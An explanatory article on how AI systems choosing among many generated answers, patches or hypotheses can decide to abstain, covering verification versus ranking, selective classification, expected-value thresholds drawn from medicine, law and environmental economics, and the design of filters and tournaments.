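# When an AI Agent Should Abstain: Choosing Among Many Machine-Generated Answers and Actions

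## The problem and the terms it needs

An AI system abstains when it gives no answer or takes no action because none of its options is good enough. A language model can now write hundreds of answers to one question, or hundreds of patches for one bug, and a program, a second model or a person must then choose which to use. A candidate is an answer, plan, patch or hypothesis that has not yet been accepted. Most methods of choosing assume that at least one candidate is good and try to find it. This assumption is often false, and the method then returns a wrong answer with no sign that it is wrong.

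*GRACE* (Picariello, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that answers questions about data tables, such as the mean and median fare in each class of a passenger list. Four copies of a language model each write and run a Python program. A judge model compares the results two at a time until two remain, and a final check, the guardrail, either accepts one of the two or rejects the whole pool. The team ran the system on 246 questions with known answers and graded every result. In 204 decisions the pool held at least one correct result, and the judges picked a correct one 176 times. In another 59 decisions every result was wrong, so the guardrail should have rejected the pool, as its instructions allowed. It rejected 6 of those pools and accepted a wrong result from the other 53.

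Distinguishing the parts of such a system helps because each needs a different repair when it is weak. The generator is the model or team of agents that produces candidates. A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate on its own merits, and can be a test suite, a proof checker, a model acting as judge or a person. A score is a number that only ranks candidates against each other. The final choice is the rule that turns verdicts and scores into an output. In GRACE, the four programming agents are the generator, the pairwise contest provides the score, and the guardrail is the verifier. The contest worked well but the guardrail did not, so a finer ranking would help little with the 59 bad pools.

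At the final choice, the system has four options for a task. It can use a candidate. It can discard its candidates and look further, as GRACE does after a rejection, when each agent gets a critique of its program and writes a new one. It can keep the pool and gather more evidence about it, for instance by running a longer test or calling in a second judge. Or it can abstain: decline, ask the user a question, hand the task over, or leave things as they are. Looking further and gathering evidence take time and money and only postpone the decision; when the budget runs out, the system has to use a candidate or abstain. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Knowing When to Quit* that a system can also abstain earlier, after reading the question or partway through writing an answer, and that the fallback may be a stronger model or a human expert.

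### Ranking and verification

*The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) distinguishes ranking from verification, and most of the subject depends on this distinction. Ranking selects the best of several candidates, so it always produces a winner if the pool isn't empty, as does majority voting. Verification accepts or rejects each candidate independently against a standard of correctness, so it can reject all of them.

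Adding "none of these" to the list does not ensure that a model will pick it when every other option is wrong. Zhong, Li and Lai (2026), in *When the Right Answer Is Missing*, tested this on Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed menu instead of writing text. One problem was 674 + 27 − 60, which makes 641. The menu offered 642, 639, 644 and "None", and Jev chose 639. Over 100 problems of this kind, Jev picked the right number 99% of the time when the menu contained it, but picked "None" only 7% of the time when the right number was missing.

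Jev could do the arithmetic. When Zhong and colleagues used its Boolean mode to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each number, it rejected all three wrong candidates in 99% of the same cases. When they gave it the sum along with the menu, it chose "None" every time it should have. In another variant, they asked about each candidate separately but had Jev choose between the labels "true" and "false". A correct candidate then outscored a wrong one about 98.5% of the time, yet Jev labelled all three candidates correctly on only 88 of 200 menus. Ranking candidates only requires their scores to be in the right order, but verifying them also requires each score to fall on the right side of the cut-off, and here the scores often did not.

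How far this applies to other models is less clear. Zhong and colleagues gave the same arithmetic menus to Qwen3.5-9B, a small language model that reasons in text before it answers, and it made no mistakes whether or not the right answer was present. Jev had no trouble rejecting menus about refund policy. The failure therefore depends on the model, the task and how the question is asked, so anyone building a selector has to test it on pools that contain no correct answer.

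### Counting right and wrong

The figures from GRACE are enough to define the usual measures. The test produced 263 decisions from 246 questions because a rejected pool leads to another attempt.

| Pool | Accepted a correct candidate | Accepted a wrong candidate | Accepted none | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held a correct candidate | 176 | 17 | 11 | 204 |
| Held only wrong candidates | 0 | 53 | 6 | 59 |
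| All pools | 176 | 70 | 17 | 263 |

The base rate is the share of correct candidates before any check. Pools averaged 3.66 working candidates, of which 2.32 were correct, so the base rate was about 63%.

A false positive is a wrong candidate that passes a check, and the table has 70 of them. Stroebl and colleagues describe a program that was supposed to keep only the positive numbers in a list but also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the standard tests because they contained only whole numbers. A false negative is a correct candidate that fails a check. If the whole GRACE selector is treated as one check, each of the 11 rejected pools that held a correct candidate had at least one false negative. Over-abstention is declining when a good candidate was available.

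Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are correct: 176 of 246, or 72%. The remaining two measures count tasks. Coverage is the share of tasks on which the system answers or acts, and selective risk is the error rate on those tasks. The 246 acceptances match the 246 questions one for one, which means that every question ended with an answer and the system, for all its ability to abstain, never finally did. Its coverage was 100% and its selective risk 28%. (When a system accepts one candidate per task, as here, selective risk is simply one minus precision. With 200 patches for a single bug the two come apart, since many patches may pass the tests and at most one gets merged.)

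Three quarters of the errors came from the 53 pools that contained no correct answer. If the guardrail had caught those pools and the system had abstained on those questions, coverage would have fallen to 193 of 246, or 78%, and selective risk to 17 of 193, or 9%.

Neither coverage nor selective risk means much alone. A system that always abstains makes no errors, but its selective risk is undefined because it has released no answers to divide by. A better selector can improve both measures at once. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained a separate model to decide which of a language model's answers to trivia questions to release. Its coverage was 31%, compared with 20% for a filter on the original model's own confidence, and the error rate among released answers was 14.5%, compared with 23%.

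### From the reject option to repeated sampling

The idea is older than language models. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, some of them worn or smudged, and treated each reading as a decision under uncertainty. Chow assigned a weight to each kind of error, to a correct reading and to a rejection, then looked for the system with the lowest expected loss. Another version of the problem fixed the rejection rate and minimised errors. In 1970 Chow published a general account of the tradeoff between errors and rejections. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, used the term selective classification and defined coverage and risk as above. They also proved that, even for simple linear classifiers, there are data on which any learner that guarantees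 zero errors must reject everything. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, allowed a small, chosen error rate and applied the method to modern image classifiers. Their classifier uses one function to make a prediction and another to decide whether to release it or answer "don't know". On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it kept errors to 2% while answering on almost 60% of images, counting an answer as right if the true label was among five guesses. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, divide the reasons for rejection into ambiguity, where a case falls between the known answers, and novelty, where it resembles nothing in the training data.

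All of that work concerns one prediction per case. Language models brought the large pool. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a model that could solve most of a set of short programming problems if it had 100 tries at each and something checked them all. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021) described a second model that scored 100 solutions to a problem and returned the top one, which is best-of-N selection, a ranking with no way to decline. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, pushed the number of tries to 10,000. On a set of real software bugs, with the projects' own tests as judge, one model went from solving 15.9% with a single try to 56% with 250. On competition mathematics, where they had no such judge, the share of problems with a correct answer somewhere in the pool rose from 82.9% at 100 tries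 to 98.4% at 10,000. The best of their voting and scoring methods went from 40.5% to 41.4%. (Brown and colleagues use the word "coverage" for the share of problems with at least one correct try, as much of this literature does. That quantity also goes by pass@k, and it says nothing about how often a system answers.)

The gap persists in newer models. *ScaleDiag* (2026) examined models that must point to the right spot on a computer screen. Drawing eight answers instead of one raised the share of items with at least one correct answer by 5 to 11 percentage points. But often only one or two of the eight were correct, and a rule that picks the most central answer misses them.

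### Two hundred patches

In an invented example, a repair agent writes 200 patches for a bug, and 5% of them are correct, which makes 10 correct patches and 190 wrong ones. The test suite passes 90% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones. On average, 9 correct patches and 9.5 wrong ones pass.

Writing 200 patches makes it more likely that at least one is correct. If each patch has a chance *s* of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* patches is correct is 1 − (1 − *s*)ⁿ. With *s* at 5%, that is 5% for one patch, 64% for twenty and over 99.9% for two hundred. But the chance of getting at least one wrong patch that passes the tests rises almost as fast. If a wrong patch has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that any given patch is wrong and passes is 0.95 × 0.05, or 4.75%. The chance of at least one such patch is then 62% after twenty and over 99.9%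 after two hundred. Using a score instead of the tests does not solve the problem, because the top score in a large pool tends to be partly due to luck (the optimizer's curse).

*When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives an upper limit, which real systems fall short of whenever some problems are harder than others. Suppose the 5% is an average over many bugs, where half yield a correct patch 10% of the time and half never do. Twenty patches then include a correct one for 44% of bugs instead of 64%, and no number of patches can raise that above 50%. For the bugs that never yield a correct patch, each extra attempt only adds another chance of a false positive. Stroebl and colleagues saw the same effect in their programming experiments. The share of false positives grew with the number of attempts because the easy tasks were solved early, and a passing program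 was more likely to be wrong on the tasks that remained.

In this example, merging a correct patch is worth 1, merging a wrong one is worth −9, and merging nothing is worth 0. Merging one of the 200 patches at random has an expected value of 0.05 × 1 − 0.95 × 9, or −8.5, which is far worse than merging nothing. Merging is better than doing nothing only if the patch is more than 90% likely to be correct. Slightly more than half of the patches that pass the test suite are wrong, so passing is not enough to justify a merge.

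## How sure a system must be before it acts

The patch example put the bar at 90%, and a short calculation shows where that figure comes from. Let *p* be the probability that a candidate is right, *b* the benefit of using it if it is right and *c* the cost of using it if it is wrong, and count abstaining as zero. Using the candidate then has an expected value of *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*. This is greater than zero only if

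*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold. A correct patch was worth 1 and a wrong one was worth −9, so the threshold is 9/10. Doubling both values does not change the threshold, because it depends only on their ratio.

| Cost of a wrong candidate, as a multiple of the benefit of a right one | Acceptance threshold |
|---|---|
| 1/4 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |
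| 99 | 99% |

In the top row, a candidate can be worth using even if it is probably wrong. For example, a coding assistant can list possible causes of a crash because the programmer can dismiss a bad suggestion in seconds.

### The cost of abstaining

Abstaining usually causes some loss, because the bug stays in the program or a customer waits for an answer. If that loss is *a*, using the candidate is better when *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* is greater than −*a*, and the threshold falls to (*c* − *a*)/(*b* + *c*). With *a* at 1, the patch needs to be only 80% likely to be correct. If abstaining caused as much loss as an error, the threshold would be zero, and any patch with some chance of being correct would be better than none. This is why a reject option makes sense only if rejecting causes less loss than a mistake, as Hendrickx and colleagues point out.

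*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) measures a system's usefulness by adding the value of each answer and subtracting a fixed amount for each abstention. A system that keeps its error rate low by answering almost nothing therefore scores poorly.

Chow's rejection rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), is the same calculation on a different scale. In its usual form, the penalty is 0 for a correct answer, 1 for an error and some fraction *r* for a rejection. The formula then gives a threshold of 1 − *r*. In the patch example, the best outcome (1) and the worst (−9) are 10 points apart. Abstaining without a penalty is 1 point below the best, so *r* is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. If abstaining loses 1 point, it is 2 points below the best, so *r* is 0.2 and the threshold is 0.8.

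*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that, under this rule, a system needs to know only whether an answer's probability of being right is above the threshold. If the threshold is 80%, the system should give the answer whether that probability is 88% or 96%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) cautions that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which no real system has. The two points are compatible because an error in the probability matters only when it puts the answer on the wrong side of the threshold. Mistaking 88% for 96% does no harm when the threshold is 80%, but it leads to a bad merge when the threshold is 90%.

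### Why the number of candidates drops out

The formula does not depend on how many candidates the generator wrote, because a wrong patch does the same damage whether it was the only patch the agent wrote or one of 200. However, the size of the pool can change *p*, the strength of the evidence for the patch the system is about to use.

In the formula, *p* is the chance that the particular patch the system merges is correct. It is easily confused with the chance that at least one of the 200 patches is correct, which was over 99.9%. The bar for *p* is 90% however many patches the agent writes and however it picks one. For a patch picked at random from those that passed the tests, *p* was 9 in 18.5, or 49%. Writing only 20 patches would leave that figure the same, because on average 0.9 correct and 0.95 wrong patches would pass. If the agent instead takes the patch with the highest score, the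 optimizer's curse makes that score weaker evidence as the pool grows.

Before any test, the odds that a patch is correct are 1 to 19, and the system needs odds of 9 to 1 before it acts. The evidence must therefore be 171 times as likely for a correct patch as for a wrong one. A correct patch passes the test suite 90% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time, so a pass supplies a factor of only 18, and further checks would have to supply the remaining factor of 9.5.

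The number of candidates affects the bar only when a system uses many of them at once and their errors make each other worse. Each error then does more harm than it would alone, so *c* has to rise.

### Choices that cannot be undone

Besides acting or never acting, a system can often wait and find out more. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this choice for projects that damage the environment, as did Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. In the version of their example retold in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008), an authority must decide whether to keep a redwood forest or open it to logging before it knows what the forest is worth. Logging is irreversible, whereas keeping the forest leaves the option of logging later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the expected benefit of the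 irreversible choice should be reduced to account for the options it closes off.

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) uses a two-period model in which the planner learns the true values at the start of the second period. Option value is the expected value of choosing after learning them, minus the value of the best choice made beforehand. It is never negative, because the planner can act on any useful information and otherwise make the original choice. It is zero if the planner learns nothing by waiting.

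Suppose a patch irreversibly rewrites a database and is 92% likely to be correct. If a correct merge is worth 1 and a wrong one loses 9, merging today has an expected value of 0.92 − 0.08 × 9, or 0.20, so the patch meets the 90% threshold. But a trial on a copy of the database will show by tomorrow whether the patch works, and a day's delay loses 0.1. If the team waits and merges the patch only if it works, the expected value is 0.92 − 0.1, or 0.82, so waiting is better. The option value, before subtracting the loss from delay, is 0.72, which equals the expected loss from a wrong merge.

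In general, when waiting will settle the question, acting today is better only if the expected loss from acting, (1 − *p*)*c*, is smaller than the loss from delay, *d*. This means *p* must exceed 1 − *d*/*c*.

| Situation | Cost of a wrong merge | Cost of waiting a day | Bar for merging today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can undo the merge | 9 | 0.1 | 98.9% |
| The team can roll it back tomorrow | 0.5 | 0.1 | 80% |
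| Nobody can undo the merge, but delay leaks data | 9 | 2 | 77.8% |

In the last row, customer data leaks until another team takes the server offline tomorrow, a loss of 2 that only a correct patch merged today would prevent. A patch that is 80% likely to be correct has an expected value of −1.0 if merged today, −1.2 if merged after the trial, and −2 if never merged, so merging today is the least bad option. Because delay causes the irreversible harm here, the required probability of correctness is lower than the original 90%.

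In climate policy, both acting and waiting can have irreversible effects. Nobody can recover money already spent on cutting greenhouse gases, but the gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries. Sunstein therefore speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and holds that waiting to learn is right only when little is lost in the meantime. A rule that an agent must always pause before an irreversible step would not account for the irreversible losses that pausing can cause.

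Option value matters much more in some cases than in others. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports a study of tropical forest in Costa Rica in which option value justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than properly valuing the forest's ordinary benefits. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the chance to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

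### Thresholds in medicine and law

Medical researchers arrived at the same formula for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit *B* as how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without it, and the harm *H* as how much worse off a healthy patient is with it. The doctor should treat if the probability of disease is above 1/(1 + *B*/*H*), which equals *c*/(*b* + *c*).

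Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, added the option of a test, which replaces the single threshold with two. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without testing above the upper one, and between them orders the test and follows its result. Both thresholds depend on the test's reliability and risk, as well as on the treatment. A cheap, safe and accurate test widens the middle range. For an AI system, the three ranges correspond to abstaining, gathering more evidence and using the candidate.

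Doctors seldom use the model, and Djulbegovic and colleagues suggest several reasons. People often do not choose by expected value, and the original model left out patients' own values. The model also goes wrong when the "disease" is the event that the treatment should prevent. For example, a patient who has had one blood clot may keep taking a drug that prevents further clots but can cause bleeding. If the next clot counts as both the disease and the harm that treatment avoids, the formula counts it twice. Djulbegovic and colleagues instead set a threshold for the risk of the event itself. This threshold is the harm of treatment divided by the share of events it prevents. In an invented example, a drug that causes serious bleeding in 2% of patients and prevents 80% of clots is worth taking if the risk of a clot is above 2.5%. For a patient who minds a serious bleed twice as much as a clot,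 the threshold is 5%.

Someone setting a threshold for merging patches can make a similar mistake. If the penalty of 9 is an average over all wrong patches, including many that do no damage, then *p* must be the chance that the patch is correct. Using the chance that it does no damage would count the harmless wrong patches twice and make merging look safer than it is.

In criminal law, the usual starting point is William Blackstone's remark that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) describes how Kaplan and Cullison independently turned this into a threshold in the late 1960s. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

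This leaves out the value of correct decisions. Lillquist, another legal scholar, gives a correct conviction a value of 1, a correct acquittal 0, a false acquittal −1 and a false conviction −10. Convicting is then 2 points better than acquitting if the defendant is guilty and 10 points worse if the defendant is innocent, so the threshold is 10/12, or 83%. Jellema reports that other reasonable values with the same ten-to-one ratio between errors give thresholds from 55% to 95%. The *b* and *c* in the formula are therefore differences in value between acting and abstaining, one for a right candidate and one for a wrong one. Whoever sets them for a repair agent should consider both the loss from rejecting a correct patch and the harm from merging a bad one.

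No threshold for conviction can guarantee ten false acquittals for each false conviction, which is the target some lawyers see in Blackstone's ratio. The result also depends on how many defendants are guilty and how good the evidence is. Similarly, a 90% bar does not mean that 10% of merged patches will be wrong. If every merged patch is at least 95% likely to be correct, the error rate will be 5% or less. An average of 90% also does not mean that each merge was justified. If half the patches are 99% likely to be correct and half are 81% likely, each of the weaker ones has an expected value of −0.9.

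### Rules that no benefit can outweigh

*Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, argues that courts should weigh consequences much as doctors do. Others reject the whole approach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* traces the criticism to Tribe in 1971, and some critics hold that a high probability alone is never enough to prove guilt.

There is a similar dispute about harmful actions. Under the formula, a large enough benefit can outweigh any harm, because the threshold approaches zero as *b* grows. A fixed prohibition rules out an action whatever the benefit. For example, doctors may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds. AI developers also write prohibitions for their agents.

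One reason to prohibit some actions outright is that extreme stakes call for probabilities nobody can check. If deleting a company's only backup could do a million times as much harm as good, an agent would need to be about 99.9999% sure that deleting it is right. Showing with 95% confidence that the agent errs less than once in a million such decisions would take about three million trials without an error. Without those trials, the agent's probability is a guess. The benefit is also an estimate, and a mistake or malicious instruction that inflates it will lower the probability required to act. A prohibition doesn't depend on either estimate, so inflating them can't weaken it.

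Sunstein describes a deeper reason to distrust the calculation. People who mourn the loss of a species mean that it was a different kind of thing from money, not just that it was worth a great deal of it, and that a single scale misrepresents it. But Sunstein does not treat such losses as infinitely bad, and adds that no particular policy follows from this way of thinking. The argument therefore does not show that a ban is better.

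The main argument against prohibitions is that abstaining can also do terrible harm. A ban amounts to making *c* infinite, which puts the threshold at exactly 100%. Since nearly every action has some tiny chance of ending in disaster, a ban on risking disaster would rule out nearly everything, including doing nothing. A workable ban has to name specific actions, such as deleting the only backup, but it will sometimes forbid the right one, for example when the backup contains a virus that is about to spread.

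Someone who weighs expected gains and losses can still accept a ban as a policy. Suppose an agent considers deleting an only backup 1,000 times. Deletion is right once and gains 100. In ten other cases the agent wrongly thinks deletion is right and loses 10,000 each time. Judging each case separately gains 100 and loses 100,000, whereas the ban gives up only the 100. Defenders of fixed prohibitions disagree with this person mainly about the rare case in which someone has established that the benefit is real and enormous, because they would keep the ban even then. Few agents can establish that by themselves, so for a short list of catastrophic actions, a ban on the agent seems the better choice on either view, with people deciding on any exception.

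### When the costs are unknown

A more practical objection is that nobody knows *b* and *c*. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* raises this objection to methods that rely on such values, and proposes limiting how many cases a classifier may reject. But such a limit still implies a ratio of *c* to *b*. If it results in a threshold of 80%, the system acts as if a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a right one does good, though nobody chose that figure. Jellema prefers to compare one's judgement about *b* and *c* with one's judgement about the threshold they imply, and to adjust each until they agree.

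Settling on one figure may also be unnecessary. Li and Hai (2026) study panels of AI models that vote to accept or reject a proposal in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Each possible rule, such as requiring five votes out of seven, has an expected loss that rises linearly with the relative weight given to a wrong acceptance. The points where these lines cross mark the range of weights over which each rule is best. If one rule is best over the whole plausible range, the exact weight does not matter. In a test with 28 models on four tasks, choosing the number of votes by this weight instead of requiring a majority cut the average loss from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale, even with a simple model that assumed independent votes.

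The same method works for a single patch. Suppose a team agrees only that a bad merge does between 4 and 19 times as much harm as a good one does good. The probability of being correct that a patch needs is then between 80% and 95%. The team should merge a patch that is 97% likely to be correct and leave out one that is 60% likely. The range doesn't settle what to do with a patch at 90%, so the team has to narrow its estimate of the harm or gather more evidence. If some members refuse to put any upper limit on the harm, the required probability approaches 100% and the method effectively prohibits merging.

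The decision is easier for the patches that passed the test suite, of which 49% were correct. Merging one at random is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad merge is less than about 95% of the benefit from a good one. For anyone who thinks breaking the program is at least as bad as fixing the bug is good, passing the test suite is not enough reason to merge any of them.

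## Removing candidates that fail a requirement

About half of the patches that passed the test suite were wrong, so the system needs other ways to narrow the pool. One is to remove every patch that fails a requirement, a condition that a candidate must meet whatever its other merits. A patch that doesn't fix the reported bug is useless, however short and readable it is. Length and readability, by contrast, can be traded off against each other, since a longer patch can be better if it is easier to follow.

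A condition is a requirement if no amount of any other quality could make up for failing it. Otherwise, it belongs in the ranking. Some properties belong in both places. For example, a team may reject any patch that makes a page take more than two seconds to load, and trade speed against simplicity below that limit. The requirement should include the figure and how to measure it, since reviewers can disagree about whether a page is "fast". A patch can meet every written requirement and still fail to do what the requester wanted.

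Requirements should be written before anyone sees the candidates. Among 200 patches, a few will look impressive, and someone who has already seen them can easily choose requirements that favour one of them. Google's Co-Scientist, a team of AI agents that proposes research hypotheses, first turns a scientist's goal into a list of constraints and criteria, such as novelty and feasibility, and only then generates hypotheses (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*).

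Weighing a requirement against other qualities weakens it. In *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*, Guan and Du (2026) had several AI judges vote on pairs of solutions to competition mathematics problems, with each judge looking at one aspect, such as domain knowledge or edge cases. They then added a conciseness judge and gave its vote up to three times the weight of the others. The chosen solutions became 13% to 16% shorter on one set of problems, and the system lost at most three correct answers on any set. This works well for someone who prefers short solutions, but not for someone with a strict length limit, because the other judges can still outvote the conciseness judge.

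### When the order changes the result

The psychologist Amos Tversky gave the best-known account of choosing by removal in *Elimination by aspects* (1972). He proposed that people often take one aspect at a time, drop every option that lacks it, and continue until one option is left. A reference entry also titled *Elimination by aspects* gives the example of a traveller who first drops hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews.

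The method's weakness is that its result can depend on which aspect comes first. Suppose the only hotels available are a three-star hotel far from the beach and a two-star hotel on the beach. Starting with stars leaves the first hotel, and starting with distance leaves the second. *Agendas and Consumer Choice* notes that constraints on the order of elimination may affect what a customer chooses, and gives an industrial sales presentation as an example. The method also still involves value judgements. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) show that it is consistent with a consumer who maximises utility when choosing the next aspect to eliminate by, instead of weighing the aspects against each other.

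The order matters here because the traveller stops as soon as one hotel is left. If three stars and a short walk were both requirements, the traveller would also apply the second test to the last hotel and find that neither hotel qualifies. Similarly, if a patch must pass every filter to survive, and each filter is a fixed pass-or-fail test, the same patches survive in any order, even if that means none do.

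### The cheapest order for filters

The same candidates survive in any order, so the order of the filters affects only the compute used. If the filters are independent, running them in increasing order of compute per candidate divided by rejection rate uses the least. Suppose filter A uses *c*₁ compute per candidate and rejects a share *r*₁, and filter B uses *c*₂ and rejects *r*₂. Running A first uses *c*₁ + (1 − *r*₁)*c*₂ per candidate, because B checks only the candidates that pass A. Running B first uses *c*₂ + (1 − *r*₂)*c*₁. The first sum is smaller exactly when *c*₁/*r*₁ is less than *c*₂/*r*₂.

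Suppose that check A takes 1 unit of work per candidate and rejects half of the candidates, while check B takes 10 units and rejects 90%. Their ratios of work to rejection rate are 2 and 11.1, so A goes first. This order takes an average of 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 units per candidate, while running B first takes 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1. For 200 patches, the totals are 1,200 and 2,020 units, and 5% of the patches survive in either order.

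The filter that uses the least compute should not run first if it rejects too few candidates. For example, a filter that uses 0.5 units but rejects only 2% of candidates has a ratio of 25 and should run after B. With three or more filters, the best order also depends on whether the filters reject candidates independently. If two test suites catch the same mistakes, the second rejects almost nothing once the first has run, so each filter's rejection rate should be measured on the candidates that reach it.

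Co-Scientist uses a similar sequence. A quick review without web search discards hypotheses that are plainly flawed or already known, and only the rest get a full review with a literature search. The quick review assesses novelty poorly. When Gottweis and colleagues gave the reviewing agent ideas that were already published, it rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 without search and 2.38 with it. Passing a known idea does little harm because the full review includes a search, but a good idea that the quick review discards is never reconsidered.

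### How wrongful eliminations add up

Each filter wrongly rejects some correct candidates, and the losses compound. If five filters each reject 5% of correct candidates, independently of each other, 0.95⁵ or about 77% remain. If no two filters reject the same correct candidate, 75% remain, and if they all reject the same ones, 95% do. A pool with ten correct patches will probably still have some left, but if it has only one, independent filters have a 23% chance of removing it.

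The risk is greater when a system removes unfinished solutions, because a long solution gives it many chances to make a mistake. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied systems that solve problems step by step. At each step, the model wrote eight continuations of every solution it was working on. A verifier scored them all, and only the few with the highest scores continued. They compared this method with plain repeated sampling, in which the model writes whole solutions and nothing is removed along the way, and counted how often at least one finished solution was correct.

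The search did better than repeated sampling when each produced a single finished solution. On grade-school problems, with a verifier that judged individual steps, it started more than 20 percentage points ahead but had fallen behind by the time there were 16 solutions. On the harder competition problems, with a verifier that predicted the final outcome, repeated sampling overtook the search at 4 solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Its lead also grew with difficulty, from 3 points on the easiest competition problems to 24 on the hardest.

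The verifier caused most of the failures. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches that Yu and colleagues analysed, it discarded, at some step, every partial solution that could still have reached the right answer. This happened most often when such solutions were rare. The search kept a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, so bad ones that the verifier overrated could displace good ones, and a larger pool contained more of these bad ones. Choosing partly at random, which gave low-scoring solutions some chance of being kept, improved the selection by 1.6 to 11.8 points.

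Yu and colleagues used two small models that are now old and did not try larger verifiers, so search could fall behind at a quite different point today. The measure also favours repeated sampling, whose extra correct solutions are useful only if something can pick them out at the end. Still, a filter on unfinished work should probably be lenient, removing only clearly hopeless candidates and keeping close calls until they are complete and can be tested.

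### Knockouts and tournaments

A system can also eliminate candidates by comparing them with each other. In a knockout, a judge compares two candidates in each match and eliminates the loser, until one candidate is left. With *N* candidates, this takes *N* − 1 matches.

*Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) gives an upper bound on the chance that a knockout tournament picks a wrong candidate when the pool contains a correct one. Suppose a judge prefers a correct candidate to a wrong one with probability at least *p*, where *p* is above 0.5, and each match takes the majority of *K* independent judgements. With *N* candidates, the chance of picking a wrong one is then at most ⌈log₂ *N*⌉ × exp(−2*K*(*p* − 0.5)²), where the first factor is the number of rounds. For 16 candidates, a judge that is right 80% of the time and 25 judgements per match, the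 bound is about 4.4%.

The formula assumes that a judge who errs once may well get the same pair right next time, but AI judges tend to repeat their mistakes. Guan and Du tested knockouts on solutions that GPT-5.2 wrote to problems from the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for high-school students. With one general judgement per match, the knockout chose a correct answer 28% of the time. Five general judgements raised this to 31%, and five judgements on different aspects raised it to 40%.

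Successive halving chooses among candidates whose quality can only be measured with noise, such as patches whose speed varies from run to run. It gives every candidate a small test, drops the worse half, and doubles the testing for each one that remains. With 64 test runs and 16 patches, each patch gets one run, the best eight get two more, the best four get another four, and the last two get another eight. Each finalist gets 15 runs in total, whereas an equal split would give every patch four. However, half of the patches are dropped after a single run, and one of them may have done badly only by chance.

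A tournament produces a winner even when every candidate is bad. The judges in Guan and Du's system can return no preference, for instance because both solutions are wrong, but if all of them do so, the program picks one of the two at random and sends it to the next round. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 solutions per contest problem, and for 57% of the problems none was correct. The tournament chose a correct solution for 41.9% of the problems and passed over one for only 1.1%, so a better tournament could gain about one percentage point. A check that rejected exactly the winners from pools with no correct solution would cut the error rate among released answers from 58% to under 3%, leaving answers to 43% of the problems.

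The winner must still meet a standard that does not depend on the other candidates, because a false hypothesis can rank first if the others are worse. In Co-Scientist's tournament, each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200, which rises when it wins a simulated debate and falls when it loses. Across 203 research goals, the top ratings rose as the system spent more time, but Gottweis and colleagues point out that these ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

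Laboratory tests provided the independent standard. Experts picked five of 30 top-ranked proposals to use existing drugs against a form of leukaemia, and three of the five drugs slowed the growth of leukaemia cells. One of three further drugs, none of which had earlier evidence for this use, also worked. In a project on liver scarring, drugs aimed at two of three proposed targets worked. So just under half of the hypotheses that had passed both the tournament and the expert review failed in the laboratory. Laboratory success also doesn't prove that a drug will work in patients. One of the successful leukaemia drugs had already shown only limited benefit when given alone in a trial with patients who had already received many treatments.

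### Abstaining when the best two are nearly tied

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show which of the leading candidates is best. Statisticians study this problem as best-arm identification. The "arms" are options, as on a row of slot machines, and each trial gives a noisy measurement of one option's quality. After a fixed number of trials, *T*, the system has to name the best option. *Bayesian Best-Arm Identification with Abstention* (Huang, Hou and Tan, 2026) works out what changes if the system may abstain in a small share of cases, α.

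The benefit turns out to be large. Without abstention, the error rate falls no faster than 1/√*T*, so halving it takes at least four times as many trials. With any fixed α above zero, it falls exponentially, at a rate that for small α is close to

exp(−α²*T* / 8κ²).

Here κ measures how common near-ties are. For a small gap *g*, the chance that the two best options differ by less than *g* is about κ*g*.

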